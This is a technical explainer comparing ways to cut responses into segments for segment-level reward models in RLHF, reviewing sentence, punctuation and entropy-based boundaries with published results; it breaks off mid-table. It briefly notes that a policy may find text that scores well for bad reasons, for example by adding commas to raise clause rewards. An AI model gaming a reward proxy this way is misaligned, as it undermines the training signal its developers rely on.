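# Choosing segment boundaries for segment-level reward models in language model RLHF

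## Why a response has to be cut before its parts can be scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. A separate model, the reward model, learns to imitate those judgements and gives new answers a numerical score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ordinarily each answer gets a single score. A segment-level reward model instead divides the answer into segments and scores each one, so its designers must decide where each segment ends. Researchers have cut at sentence ends, at punctuation marks, at points where the language model's prediction of the next token is uncertain, after every few tokens, and at changes of meaning or function. They disagree about which is best, and there are few experiments that might settle the question.

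### RLHF in three steps

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the standard recipe to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model. Developers start with a language model that can only continue text and fine-tune it on questions paired with good answers, which produces the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next they collect preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. They use these pairs to train a reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the SFT model. In the final step, reinforcement learning, the SFT model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses the scores to adjust the SFT model's parameters. The model being trained in this step is called the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token given the text so far. A token is the unit of text a language model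 reads and writes, on average about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT's reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

Leading models now go through many more stages than this. One is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem, so no learned reward model is needed. RLHF is still used for qualities that no program can check, such as tone.

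A reward model has almost the same architecture as the language model it comes from. Developers remove the final layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. They read that number off at the last token of the response. To train it they use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the preferred response of a pair and $y_l$ for the other. The probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is then $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

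$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is about 0.31 if the preferred response scores one point higher than its rival, 0.69 if the two tie, and 1.31 if the preferred response scores one point lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. For the same score difference, the loss is also the same whichever words made the preferred response better.

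In the reinforcement learning step the policy does not simply chase the score. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy under enough pressure will find text that scores well for bad reasons. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting from the SFT model:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

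Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, which is on average the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), the penalty stops the policy from settling too early on one kind of answer and keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

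The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). A further network, the value model, predicts at every point in a response how much reward is still to come. The advantage $A_t$ of a token measures how much better that choice did than expected. PPO takes the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response, and maximizes

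$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Training makes a token with a positive advantage more likely, but the objective stops increasing once the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one passes $1+\epsilon$, so no batch of responses can change the policy very much.

### One score for hundreds of choices

PPO works token by token, while the reward model's verdict covers the whole response. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, write out what each token actually receives in a response of $T$ tokens:

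$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \mathbb{1}[t=T]\; r(x,y)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is typically the SFT model. Each token receives a small penalty for drift from this model, but only the last token receives the score. The score is a sparse reward, whereas a dense reward would give feedback throughout the response. Some papers call the whole-response reward a bandit reward, after problems in which an agent makes one choice and gets one reward.

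The difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of the response raised or lowered the reward. Suppose a policy writes a sound first paragraph and then invents a fact in the second. The response gets a low score, but the score doesn't show that the invented fact was the cause. Over enough samples the confusion averages out, because sound paragraphs also appear in responses that score well, but individual updates are noisy and learning is slow. Credit assignment is harder in longer responses. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts responses in early RLHF at around 500 tokens and those for hard competition mathematics at 10,000 to more than 30,000.

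The value model should help, since it estimates the expected reward separately at each token. But the accuracy of those estimates is disputed, and some newer algorithms drop the value model and give every token in a response the same advantage. Zhang calls this crude but grants that it works for shorter responses. A single reward for the whole response is therefore a serious alternative to scoring segments, and it was used to train InstructGPT.

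### Why not score every token?

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, object to having the reward model score each token because many tokens cannot sensibly be scored on their own. The vocabulary of Llama 3.1, a family of models from Meta, includes "Brit", "cod", "neo" and "redd". Whether "cod" was a good choice depends on whether the next token turns it into "coding" or leaves it as the name of a fish, and a reward model that reads from left to right has to score "cod" before it sees that token. Whole words can have the same problem. Chai, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *MA-RLHF*, give the example of "Big Apple", where neither word alone means New York.

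The preference data is also a problem, because annotators compared whole responses and did not judge individual tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a noisy judgement more finely than the annotators would have can amplify the noise and destabilize training.

Token-level rewards can still improve on a whole-response reward. Yin and colleagues compared the two on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares responses. Token-level rewards achieved a higher length-controlled win rate, which is adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage, with all three starting models, by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, they did worse than the whole-response reward with one of the three. The argument from word fragments is a reason to expect larger units to work better, but it does not show that token-level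 scoring fails.

### Segment scores from whole-response preferences

A segment-level reward model takes the middle course. A segmenter, which may be a simple rule or another model, divides the response $y$ into segments $a_1, \dots, a_K$, each a run of consecutive tokens. The reward model gives each segment a score in its context, $r(a_k \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{k-1})$. An aggregation function $f$, for instance an average, combines these into a score for the response:

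$$e(x,y) = f\big(r(a_1 \mid x),\; r(a_2 \mid x, a_1),\; \dots,\; r(a_K \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{K-1})\big)$$

The combined score then takes the place of $r(x,y)$ in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seg}} = -\log \sigma\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training uses the same preference data as before, with no labels on individual segments. A process reward model, which scores the steps of a reasoning chain, normally needs a judgement on every step. Yin and colleagues point out that these judgements are hard to get for dialogue or summaries, where people can compare two finished texts but have no clear standard for whether a single step is correct.

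However, the labels only loosely determine the segment scores. Suppose $f$ averages the segment scores and a three-segment response should score 1. Segment scores of 1, 1 and 1 satisfy the loss, but so do 3, 0 and 0. Only patterns across many pairs can distinguish the two, as when a certain kind of segment keeps appearing in preferred responses and its score rises. The segmenter therefore affects what the model can learn, because it determines the units in which these patterns can appear.

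The model's output at the end of a segment is a prefix score, which reflects the prompt and all of the response up to that point. Yin and colleagues use this score as the segment's reward. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) subtracts the prefix score at the previous boundary, so a sentence's reward is the change in score from its start to its end. In that design, a misplaced boundary affects the rewards of the segments on both sides of it.

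### Three places for a boundary

RLHF can use segment boundaries when training the reward model, scoring the policy's responses, and grouping tokens for the policy update. Studies differ in which of these steps they change, even when they use the same terms.

Yin and colleagues use segments both to train the reward model and to score responses. They describe a segment as a single action of the policy, but they split each segment's reward evenly among its tokens and then use ordinary PPO, which updates token by token. The 2025 sentence-level model is also used with token-level updates.

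Other methods keep a trained whole-response reward model and use segment boundaries only for scoring. Cao and colleagues blank out different combinations of segments, see how the score changes, and credit each segment with its average contribution, known in cooperative game theory as its Shapley value. The segments are tokens in very short responses, grammatical phrases in longer ones and sentences in the longest. Chen and colleagues rewrite sentences one at a time to estimate their influence, divide the score among the sentences, and then divide each sentence's share among its tokens. An earlier method, *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), uses no segments and spreads the score over tokens according to the reward model's attention weights.

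Chai and colleagues change only the policy update. They group tokens into macro actions, and PPO treats each macro action as a single decision, with one advantage and a ratio $\rho$ computed from the joint probability of its tokens. The reward model still scores complete responses. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) also estimates one advantage per segment, and its segments need not be complete in meaning. Results from either method are evidence about the policy update, and only indirectly about where a reward model should cut a response.

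Yin and colleagues showed in one experiment how much the distinction can matter. They trained a reward model on either whole responses or segments, then used it to score either whole responses or segments. The policy was Phi3-mini Instruct, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. Before the experiment, it had a length-controlled win rate of 18.89% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Reward model trained on | Responses scored by | Length-controlled win rate |
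|---|---|---|
| Whole responses | Whole response | 27.05% |
| Segments | Segment | 31.05% |
| Segments | Whole response | 27.15% |
| Whole responses | Segment | 14.39% |

When Yin and colleagues scored segments with a reward model trained on whole responses, the policy ended up worse than it started, and its average answer shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. They conclude that scoring by segment requires a reward model trained by segment. That may be too broad, because Cao and colleagues also score segments with a whole-response model and report faster learning than with the sparse reward. Their segment rewards, however, always add up to the score of the complete response. Prefix scores from a whole-response model don't necessarily do so, which may explain Yin and colleagues' result.

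### An example to cut

Suppose someone asks a language model why their bread did not rise, and it answers:

> Your yeast was probably dead. Very hot water kills it, and so does age. Next time, you could stir it into warm water and wait for foam.

The answer has 30 tokens if each word and punctuation mark counts as one, though a real tokenizer might give a slightly different number. Slashes mark the cuts.

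| Rule | Segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave whole | 1 | Your yeast was probably dead. Very hot water kills it, and so does age. Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
| Cut at sentences | 3 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and so does age. / Next time, stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
| Cut at every punctuation mark | 5 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, / and so does age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |
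| Cut every five tokens | 6 | Your yeast was probably dead / . Very hot water kills / it, and so does / age. Next time, / stir it into warm water / and wait for foam. |

Changing "hot" to "cold" makes the second sentence false, since cold water slows yeast without killing it. A score for the whole response spreads the penalty over 30 tokens. Cutting at sentences narrows it to 11 tokens, and cutting at punctuation narrows it to the six in "Very cold water kills it," including the comma. The five-token rule produces segments just as short, but it splits the false claim across two of them, and the second also contains the start of a true claim.

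The punctuation rule and the five-token rule produce almost the same number of segments but share only one cut, after "Next time,". Despite its name, the "sentence" baseline of Yin and colleagues also splits at commas, colons and semicolons, so it would cut this answer into five segments instead of three.

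## The case for cutting at sentences and punctuation

Only the sentence rule divides the bread answer into segments that a reader could judge one by one. A reader can judge whether "Your yeast was probably dead" is a plausible diagnosis, but can't judge "Next time," or the five-token segment "it, and so does" on its own.

Supporters of sentence boundaries appeal to human judgement as well as grammar. Chen and colleagues observe that raters ask whether a claim is correct, whether the response follows an instruction, or whether a refusal is appropriate. Raters can usually answer these questions about a sentence, but rarely about a token. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* argues from the familiar objection that a single token means too little to score.

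Chen and colleagues want the reward split fairly between sentences, so that one striking sentence does not get the credit due to others that support it. They want an uneven split within each sentence, because a wrong name, number or negation can ruin the sentence, while changing a filler word seldom matters.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) asked annotators to mark the words that contained errors in answers to factual questions, keeping each marked span as short as possible. Two people annotated each of 300 answers. They seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but for 92% of sentences they agreed on whether the sentence contained a factual error. People can apparently identify a faulty sentence more reliably than the faulty words in it. However, some of this agreement would come with any coarser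 unit, even a 15-token window, because two marks that nearly coincide would then count as a match.

### Finding where sentences end

The simplest segmenter cuts after every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It fails on the decimal 3.5, on a function call such as `np.mean(x)`, on most other code, and on languages its author did not plan for, such as Thai, which has no mark that ends a sentence. Cutting at commas too, as Yin and colleagues do in their punctuation baseline, adds false cuts inside numbers and lists.

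Software libraries add exceptions to the rule. PySBD uses handwritten patterns for each language. NLTK, a widely used Python library, learns from raw text which full stops belong to abbreviations and treats the remaining punctuation as sentence ends.

A trained splitter predicts the boundaries instead. Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues (2024) describe one called SaT in *Segment Any Text*, and the 2025 sentence-level reward model uses it. They further trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on web text in 85 languages. They removed the newlines from the text and had the model estimate the probability that a newline had followed each token, which requires no human labels. Newlines mostly mark the ends of paragraphs, but the end of a paragraph is also the end of a sentence, so the model gives other sentence ends a raised probability too. Lowering the cutoff, in this case to 0.025,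 is enough to make the model split text into sentences.

To stop the model from relying on punctuation, Frohmann and colleagues randomly deleted some of it during training and removed all punctuation and capitalization from a tenth of the samples. They then trained a second version further on text already divided into sentences, some of it clean and the rest corrupted to look like speech transcripts or careless forum posts, with doubled exclamation marks and missing spaces.

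They also limited the first version to looking at most 48 tokens ahead, divided evenly among the model's layers. Without this limit, the model did very badly on short texts. On one set of sentence pairs, the three-layer model split 3.5% of pairs perfectly without the limit and 82.2% with it. The second version hardly needed the limit, so they dropped it. Looking ahead is not a problem in RLHF, because the segmenter can run after the policy has finished its response.

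Frohmann and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boundaries that are correct with the share of true boundaries found. The table gives averages over three collections of ordinary English text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Segmenter | How it finds boundaries | F1, English |
|---|---|---|
| PySBD | Handwritten punctuation rules | 69.6 |
| NLTK | Punctuation, with learned abbreviations | 92.2 |
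| Llama 3 8B | A prompt asking for one sentence per line | 95.3 |
| SaT, second version | Trained boundary prediction | 96.5 |

The gap is far larger on text that mixes two languages and has lost its punctuation and capitals, where NLTK and PySBD score below 1 and a larger SaT model scores 54.4. A general language model can also be prompted to divide text, but it sometimes rewrites the text. Llama 3 8B altered 1.5% of the characters in song lyrics despite an instruction to change nothing. Such changes would be awkward in RLHF, where each score must be assigned to the exact tokens the policy wrote.

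Chat models usually punctuate well, so for ordinary prose the gap of about four points between NLTK and SaT is the more relevant one. Code, mathematics and formatted lists are harder, and none of them appear in the eight collections that Frohmann and colleagues used, which include news, subtitles, tweets, talks, legal documents and lyrics. SaT can adapt to a new kind of text from as few as 16 sentences with marked boundaries. This might help with lists, but it is less clear what would count as a sentence in a program.

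### Scoring a sentence by the change it makes

*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* sets out the fullest version of the sentence view. SaT first divides every response in the preference data, and a marker goes in at the end of each sentence. Write $s_k$ for the prefix score at the marker after sentence $k$, and $s_0$ for the score before the response begins. The reward for sentence $k$ is then

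$$r_k = s_k - s_{k-1}$$

If "hot" were changed to "cold" in the bread answer, the prefix scores might be 0 at the start and 0.7, 0.1 and 0.6 after the three sentences. Each sentence's reward is the change in score, so the rewards are 0.7, −0.6 and 0.5. The false second sentence gets a penalty, and the sound advice after it gets credit for raising the score again. If the prefix scores were the rewards, the false sentence would still get 0.1.

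An attention mechanism, trained along with the rest of the reward model, gives each sentence a weight $w_k$. The response score is the weighted sum

$$e(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,(s_k - s_{k-1})$$

and this goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. With weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the altered bread answer scores −0.12. With equal weights of one third it scores 0.2.

Without unequal weights the sentence boundaries would hardly matter in training. If every weight were 1, the intermediate scores would cancel and leave $s_K - s_0$. Both responses in a pair share the same prompt, so $s_0$ would cancel as well, and the loss would be exactly that of a whole-response reward model, apart from any effect of the markers themselves. Rearranging the sum shows how the boundaries enter:

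$$e(x,y) = w_K s_K - w_1 s_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, s_k$$

The score at a boundary affects the response score in proportion to the difference between the weights on either side, so it has no effect when the two sentences have equal weight. The effects of the segmenter and the attention mechanism therefore depend on each other, and a result for one is weak evidence about the other alone.

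During reinforcement learning, the method maps each sentence end that SaT finds in the text to the token where it falls and assigns the reward there. Earlier tokens in the sentence receive credit through the advantage estimate, which includes later rewards.

### What sentence rewards gained

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward model on preference pairs from the public UltraFeedback dataset and used a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model as the policy. Because UltraFeedback's judgements came from GPT-4 rather than human raters, the experiment can test whether sentence rewards work, but not the claim that people judge responses sentence by sentence.

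Some of the tests evaluate the reward model without changing the policy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score, the sentence-level model beat the whole-response model by 2.7%. In best-of-32 sampling, the policy writes 32 responses to a prompt and the reward model picks one. Both tests use only the score for the whole response, so they measure whether training by sentence improves the reward model's scoring of complete responses, but not credit assignment.

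The RewardBench gain also can't be attributed to sentence boundaries alone, because the sentence-level model differs from the model it was compared with in its markers, subtraction and attention weights as well as in having boundaries.

On AlpacaEval, the researchers compared sentence rewards with each of the two alternatives.

| Sentence rewards against | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
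| Whole-response reward | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |

After adjusting for length, the lead over the whole-response reward almost disappears, which suggests that much of it came from longer answers. With 805 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so 51.4% is hard to tell from a tie. But the lead over token rewards grows, presumably because the policy trained with sentence rewards wrote shorter answers than the one trained with token rewards.

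Combining the length-controlled figures would rank token rewards below a single reward for the whole response. Yin and colleagues found the opposite on AlpacaEval 2.0 with all three of their starting models. The two studies built their token-level reward models differently, and a weak token baseline could account for part of the 62.8%. On this evidence, sentence rewards clearly improve on one version of token rewards, but it is doubtful that they improve on a whole-response reward.

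The researchers also compared three sizes of SaT. The largest improved the result by only 0.06% and lengthened training by 19.7%, so a smaller one is the better choice for everyday use. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether accurate boundaries matter, because all three sizes split sentences well and probably agree on most sentence ends in well-punctuated English. A comparison with a crude punctuation rule, on responses full of code and decimals, would have been more informative.

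### An earlier comparison of sentences with whole texts

Wu and colleagues had used the same subtraction two years earlier, in an experiment on toxic language. They trained two copies of GPT-2 large, a 2019 OpenAI model, to continue prompts known to provoke offensive text. They computed the rewards with Perspective, a toxicity detector that rates text from 0 to 1. One copy received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the fall in toxicity that the sentence caused.

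This is an unusually clean comparison of granularities. The same detector scored both policies, and the sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward except for a constant, so the difference is when the policy receives the rewards.

Wu and colleagues sampled four continuations of each test prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. The average score was 0.192 for GPT-2 before training, 0.130 after training with the whole-text reward and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell faster during training and fluency declined less. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 9.58 to 9.77 with sentence rewards and to 11.75 with the whole-text reward.

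Wu and colleagues tuned each policy separately, aiming for similar perplexity in both, and chose a KL penalty of 0.3 for the whole-text reward and 0.1 for sentence rewards. The higher penalty discouraged the whole-text policy more strongly from departing from its starting point, which may have limited its progress on toxicity.

The continuations were also short, at most 48 tokens (about 36 words, or two or three sentences). Credit assignment was therefore a small problem, but sentence rewards still helped. Toxicity suits sentence rewards particularly well because an insult is offensive at the point where it appears. The experiment is good evidence for dividing the reward, but it doesn't show whether the division has to follow sentences, because no arm cut every ten or fifteen tokens.

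### Do different faults need different units?

After studying toxicity, which is a single fault, Wu and colleagues turned to a task with several: writing paragraph-length answers to factual questions using supplied Wikipedia passages. They trained a separate reward model for each of three kinds of fault and chose the unit of text each one would score after checking how well two annotators agreed.

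| Fault | Unit scored | Annotators agreed on |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Clause | 83% of clauses |
| False or unverifiable statements | Sentence | 92% of sentences |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% of answers |

A "clause" here is any piece left by cutting sentences at commas and semicolons, so it may not contain a verb. Wu and colleagues report agreement on each fault only at the unit they chose, so the percentages don't show that it was the best unit for that fault. Some faults were also more common than others, which affects how often annotators would agree by chance. For example, annotators judged 75% of answers incomplete, and two people labelling at random at that rate would agree on 62.5% of answers.

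There are still good reasons for the assignment. Padding often occupies one clause of an otherwise useful sentence, and missing information is not in any sentence. If the bread answer had left out the advice about testing yeast in warm water, both remaining sentences would still be fine.

Wu and colleagues trained a policy from Google's T5-large to maximize the weighted sum of the three rewards. They compared it with a policy trained on ordinary whole-response preferences from the same annotators. On 200 test questions, annotators found the new policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. It also made fewer relevance and factual errors. On overall quality, 30.5% of its answers were better and 24.5% were worse. This difference, 61 answers against 49, could easily be due to chance.

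The two policies in this comparison differed in their training labels as well as their segment size. The new policy learned from labels for specific faults, while the other learned only from which answer people preferred. The reward models' accuracy suggests that the labels mattered apart from segment size. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the overall preference model picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. Both score whole answers, so segment size cannot explain the gap. A narrower question may be easier to learn, but the completeness pairs may also have been cleaner data, since they came from a formula applied to corrected answers.

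Mixing units also lets punctuation change the balance between relevance and accuracy. The relevance model gives +1 to each clause without a fault and −1 to each clause with one, and the factual model does the same for sentences. The relevance weight is 0.3 and the factual weight is 0.5. A true and relevant sentence without commas therefore gets a reward of 0.8, while the same content written with two commas gets 1.4 because it has three clauses. A policy could in principle increase its reward by adding commas. Averaging the relevance scores over clauses would remove that incentive.

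The three rewards traded off against one another in training. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, average answer length rose from 102 to 179 tokens as the policy copied large parts of the passages. Removing the factual reward cut the length to 78 tokens, and the share of sentences that the factual model passed fell from 82.5% to 64.0%. Lowering only the relevance weight, from 0.4 to 0.2, had a similar but smaller effect. Average length rose from 75 to 110 tokens, and the answers became less focused but more factual and more complete.

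The case for using different units is persuasive for missing information, which cannot be traced to a particular sentence. The case for choosing between clauses and sentences is untested, because Wu and colleagues did not train a factual reward on clauses or a relevance reward on sentences.

The 2025 sentence-level model has to handle all these faults with one kind of segment. Its prefix scores can reflect an omission, but an omission becomes certain only when the response ends, so the penalty is likely to fall on the last sentence, which may have nothing wrong with it.

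## The case for cutting where the model is uncertain

Sentence boundaries depend on writing conventions that programs and formatted lists may not follow. Yin and colleagues instead take their boundaries from the SFT model's predictions. They assume that tokens inside a unit of meaning are easy to predict and that the first token of a new unit is hard. In the bread answer, for example, "time" is easy to predict after "Next", but the answer could continue in many ways after "Next time,". The idea comes from *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to generate responses piece by piece.

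### The entropy rule

Shannon entropy measures how spread out a model's probabilities for the next token are. At position $i$ of a response it is

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\ln \pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token is certain and $\ln N$ if $N$ tokens are equally likely. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 10.4.

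Yin and colleagues start a new segment at token $i$ if the entropy $H_i$ is above a cutoff. They used 1.75 for two small Phi models and 2.0 for Llama 3 8B. The entropy is probably in nats (units based on the natural logarithm), because the experiments build on OpenRLHF, which uses PyTorch, and PyTorch's standard logarithm is the natural one. In nats, a cutoff of 1.75 corresponds to a choice among $e^{1.75} \approx 5.8$ equally likely tokens. With base-2 logarithms, it would correspond to 3.4 tokens.

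The same SFT model divides both the preference data and the policy's responses, and it stays fixed during training, so a given text always gets the same cuts however much the policy changes. Computing the entropies also adds little work during reinforcement learning, since PPO already runs the SFT model over every response to calculate the KL penalty.

Here is the bread answer with an invented entropy for each token.

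| Sentence | Entropy just before each token |
|---|---|
| First | Your 1.4, yeast 1.6, was 0.9, probably 1.4, dead 1.2, full stop 0.6 |
| Second | Very 2.8, hot 1.5, water 0.1, kills 1.1, it 0.7, comma 1.3, and 1.0, so 2.0, does 0.1, age 1.9, full stop 0.3 |
| Third | Next 2.6, time 0.2, comma 0.1, stir 2.4, it 0.5, into 0.6, warm 0.9, water 0.1, and 1.2, wait 1.8, for 0.4, foam 1.3, full stop 0.5 |

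Two cutoffs give these segments:

| Cutoff | Segments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 7 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and / so does / age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water and / wait for foam. |
| 2.25 | 4 | Your yeast was probably dead. / Very hot water kills it, and so does age. / Next time, / stir it into warm water and wait for foam. |

Raising the cutoff removes some cuts without moving the others. At 2.25, the segments nearly match those from the punctuation rule, except that there is no cut at one comma. At 1.75, the segments look less natural. The word "and" joins the text before it because the model was less uncertain when predicting "and" than when predicting what followed. "Age" is a segment by itself because many things can kill yeast, so the model was uncertain in the middle of a clause.

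### Uncertain positions and unlikely tokens

Entropy describes the model's uncertainty before it draws a token. The improbability of the token it actually draws, $-\ln \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, is a different quantity, usually called surprisal. The two can disagree completely:

| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Token drawn | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "Very hot" | "water" 0.99, "milk" 0.01 | 0.06 | "milk" | 4.61 |
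| Start of the third sentence | "Next" 0.5, fifty others 0.01 each | 2.65 | "Next" | 0.69 |

With a cutoff of 1.75, the entropy rule cuts before "Next" and leaves "Very hot milk" whole. A surprisal rule with the same cutoff splits "Very hot milk" and does not cut before "Next". The example also shows that entropy can exceed the cutoff even when one token is clearly the most likely, if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many others.

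Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might draw, so the surprisal of the drawn token is a noisier signal of the same uncertainty. *Mitigating Overthinking through Reasoning Shaping* (2025) uses surprisal as one of two ways to divide mathematical reasoning, cutting where the probability of the drawn token reaches a local low. Its justification is that more continuations are plausible when a new segment begins, which is an argument for using entropy instead.

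Entropy has an advantage over surprisal for credit assignment. Suppose two responses are identical up to some point and then diverge. The SFT model's entropy at that point is the same for both, so either both start a new segment there or neither does. A surprisal rule might start a new segment only in the response with the less likely token, and the rewards for the two choices would then cover different stretches of text.

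### Does uncertainty mark a new unit?

The evidence that entropy spikes mark boundaries is strongest for words. *Efficient Transformers with Dynamic Token Pooling* (2022) uses these spikes to shorten the sequences a model processes, and cites work from 1998 showing that they overlap significantly with word boundaries. *Entropy-Driven Pre-Tokenization for Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) applies the idea to Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A GPT-2 model trained on Chinese reads a sentence one character at a time, and each peak in its entropy becomes a boundary.

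Both cases support using the rule to avoid splitting words. Once a model has written "cod" in an answer about programming, "ing" is easy to predict, so the rule is unlikely to cut between them. But segments for a reward model should be large enough for a reader to judge, and a single word usually isn't.

*Swordsman* (2026) offers a theoretical argument for larger units in diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing strictly from left to right. It argues that the number of plausible next tokens changes smoothly within a phrase and abruptly at the start of a new one. A 5% rise in the number of equally likely tokens adds $\ln 1.05 \approx 0.05$ to the entropy, while a tripling adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$, so the boundary should stand out. The conclusion follows if phrases behave this way, but the argument assumes most of what it needed to establish by supposing that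 they do.

The argument is also about changes in entropy, whereas Yin and colleagues cut according to its level. If entropy rises above the cutoff and stays there for five tokens, their rule makes five cuts, though only the first token marks a change.

Entropy has other causes too. *The Stable Entropy Hypothesis and Entropy-Aware Decoding* (2023) reports that entropy varies greatly from token to token, and suggests fixed phrases, function words, words made of several tokens, abbreviations and punctuation as possible reasons. A name or a number can be hard to predict in the middle of a clause, as "age" was in the bread answer. A new unit can also begin with a predictable token. "On the other hand" may be the obvious continuation after "On the one hand" and a complete argument, and each new number in a numbered list is nearly certain.

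Repetition is a more serious problem. Language models become confident when they copy earlier text, so a sentence repeated three times may contain no uncertain token after the first copy. The rule would then put all the repetitions into one segment, and the reward model would penalize them only once, whereas splitting by sentence would let it penalize each copy.

### Cutting at decisions

Another argument for using entropy to place boundaries does not require segments to be complete in meaning. If the policy had only one plausible next token, it made no real choice there and has little to learn from the reward. A segment that begins at an uncertain token contains a choice and the predictable text that followed from it, so it is a sensible unit to credit.

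*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) tests part of this on problems that combine text and images. A large jump in its value model's estimates from one token to the next suggests an important decision there. Such jumps were more common among high-entropy tokens than among tokens in general, and the difference grew as the entropy cutoff rose. This finding is more relevant to RLHF than an overlap with word boundaries. But it depends on the value model's accuracy, and it shows only that decisions are more frequent at uncertain tokens, not that most uncertain tokens are decisions.

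A short calculation gives a further reason. When a policy learns from a token, the signal is the gradient of the token's log probability with respect to the model's raw outputs. If $p$ is the vector of next-token probabilities, the average squared size of that gradient is

$$1 - \sum_v p_v^2$$

The average signal is 0.02 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.9 when ten tokens are equally likely. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) proves that making a distribution more even increases both the average signal and the entropy. However, positions with higher entropy don't always have a higher average signal. The distribution before "Next" in the earlier example has a higher entropy than ten equally likely tokens (2.65 against 2.30) but a smaller average signal (0.745 against 0.9).

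The argument from decisions applies mainly to the policy update. It gives no particular reason to expect segments cut this way to be easier for a reward model to score.

### Entropy against the alternatives

Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of four ways of dividing responses, then used each model to train a policy. Three of the four used the same code with different entropy cutoffs. A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, and a cutoff of 1,000 is never reached, so the whole response gets one score. Sharing code makes the comparison better controlled than most, although PPO's limit on changes to the value model was slightly looser for token and entropy rewards than for the whole-response reward.

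The fourth is the paper's "sentence" baseline. The table calls it "punctuation" because it also cuts at commas, so it is really a test of clauses. All the policies started from Phi3-mini Instruct. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries, and its scores here are win rates not adjusted for length.

| Unit scored | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Average characters | Arena-Hard |
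|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Punctuation | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% |
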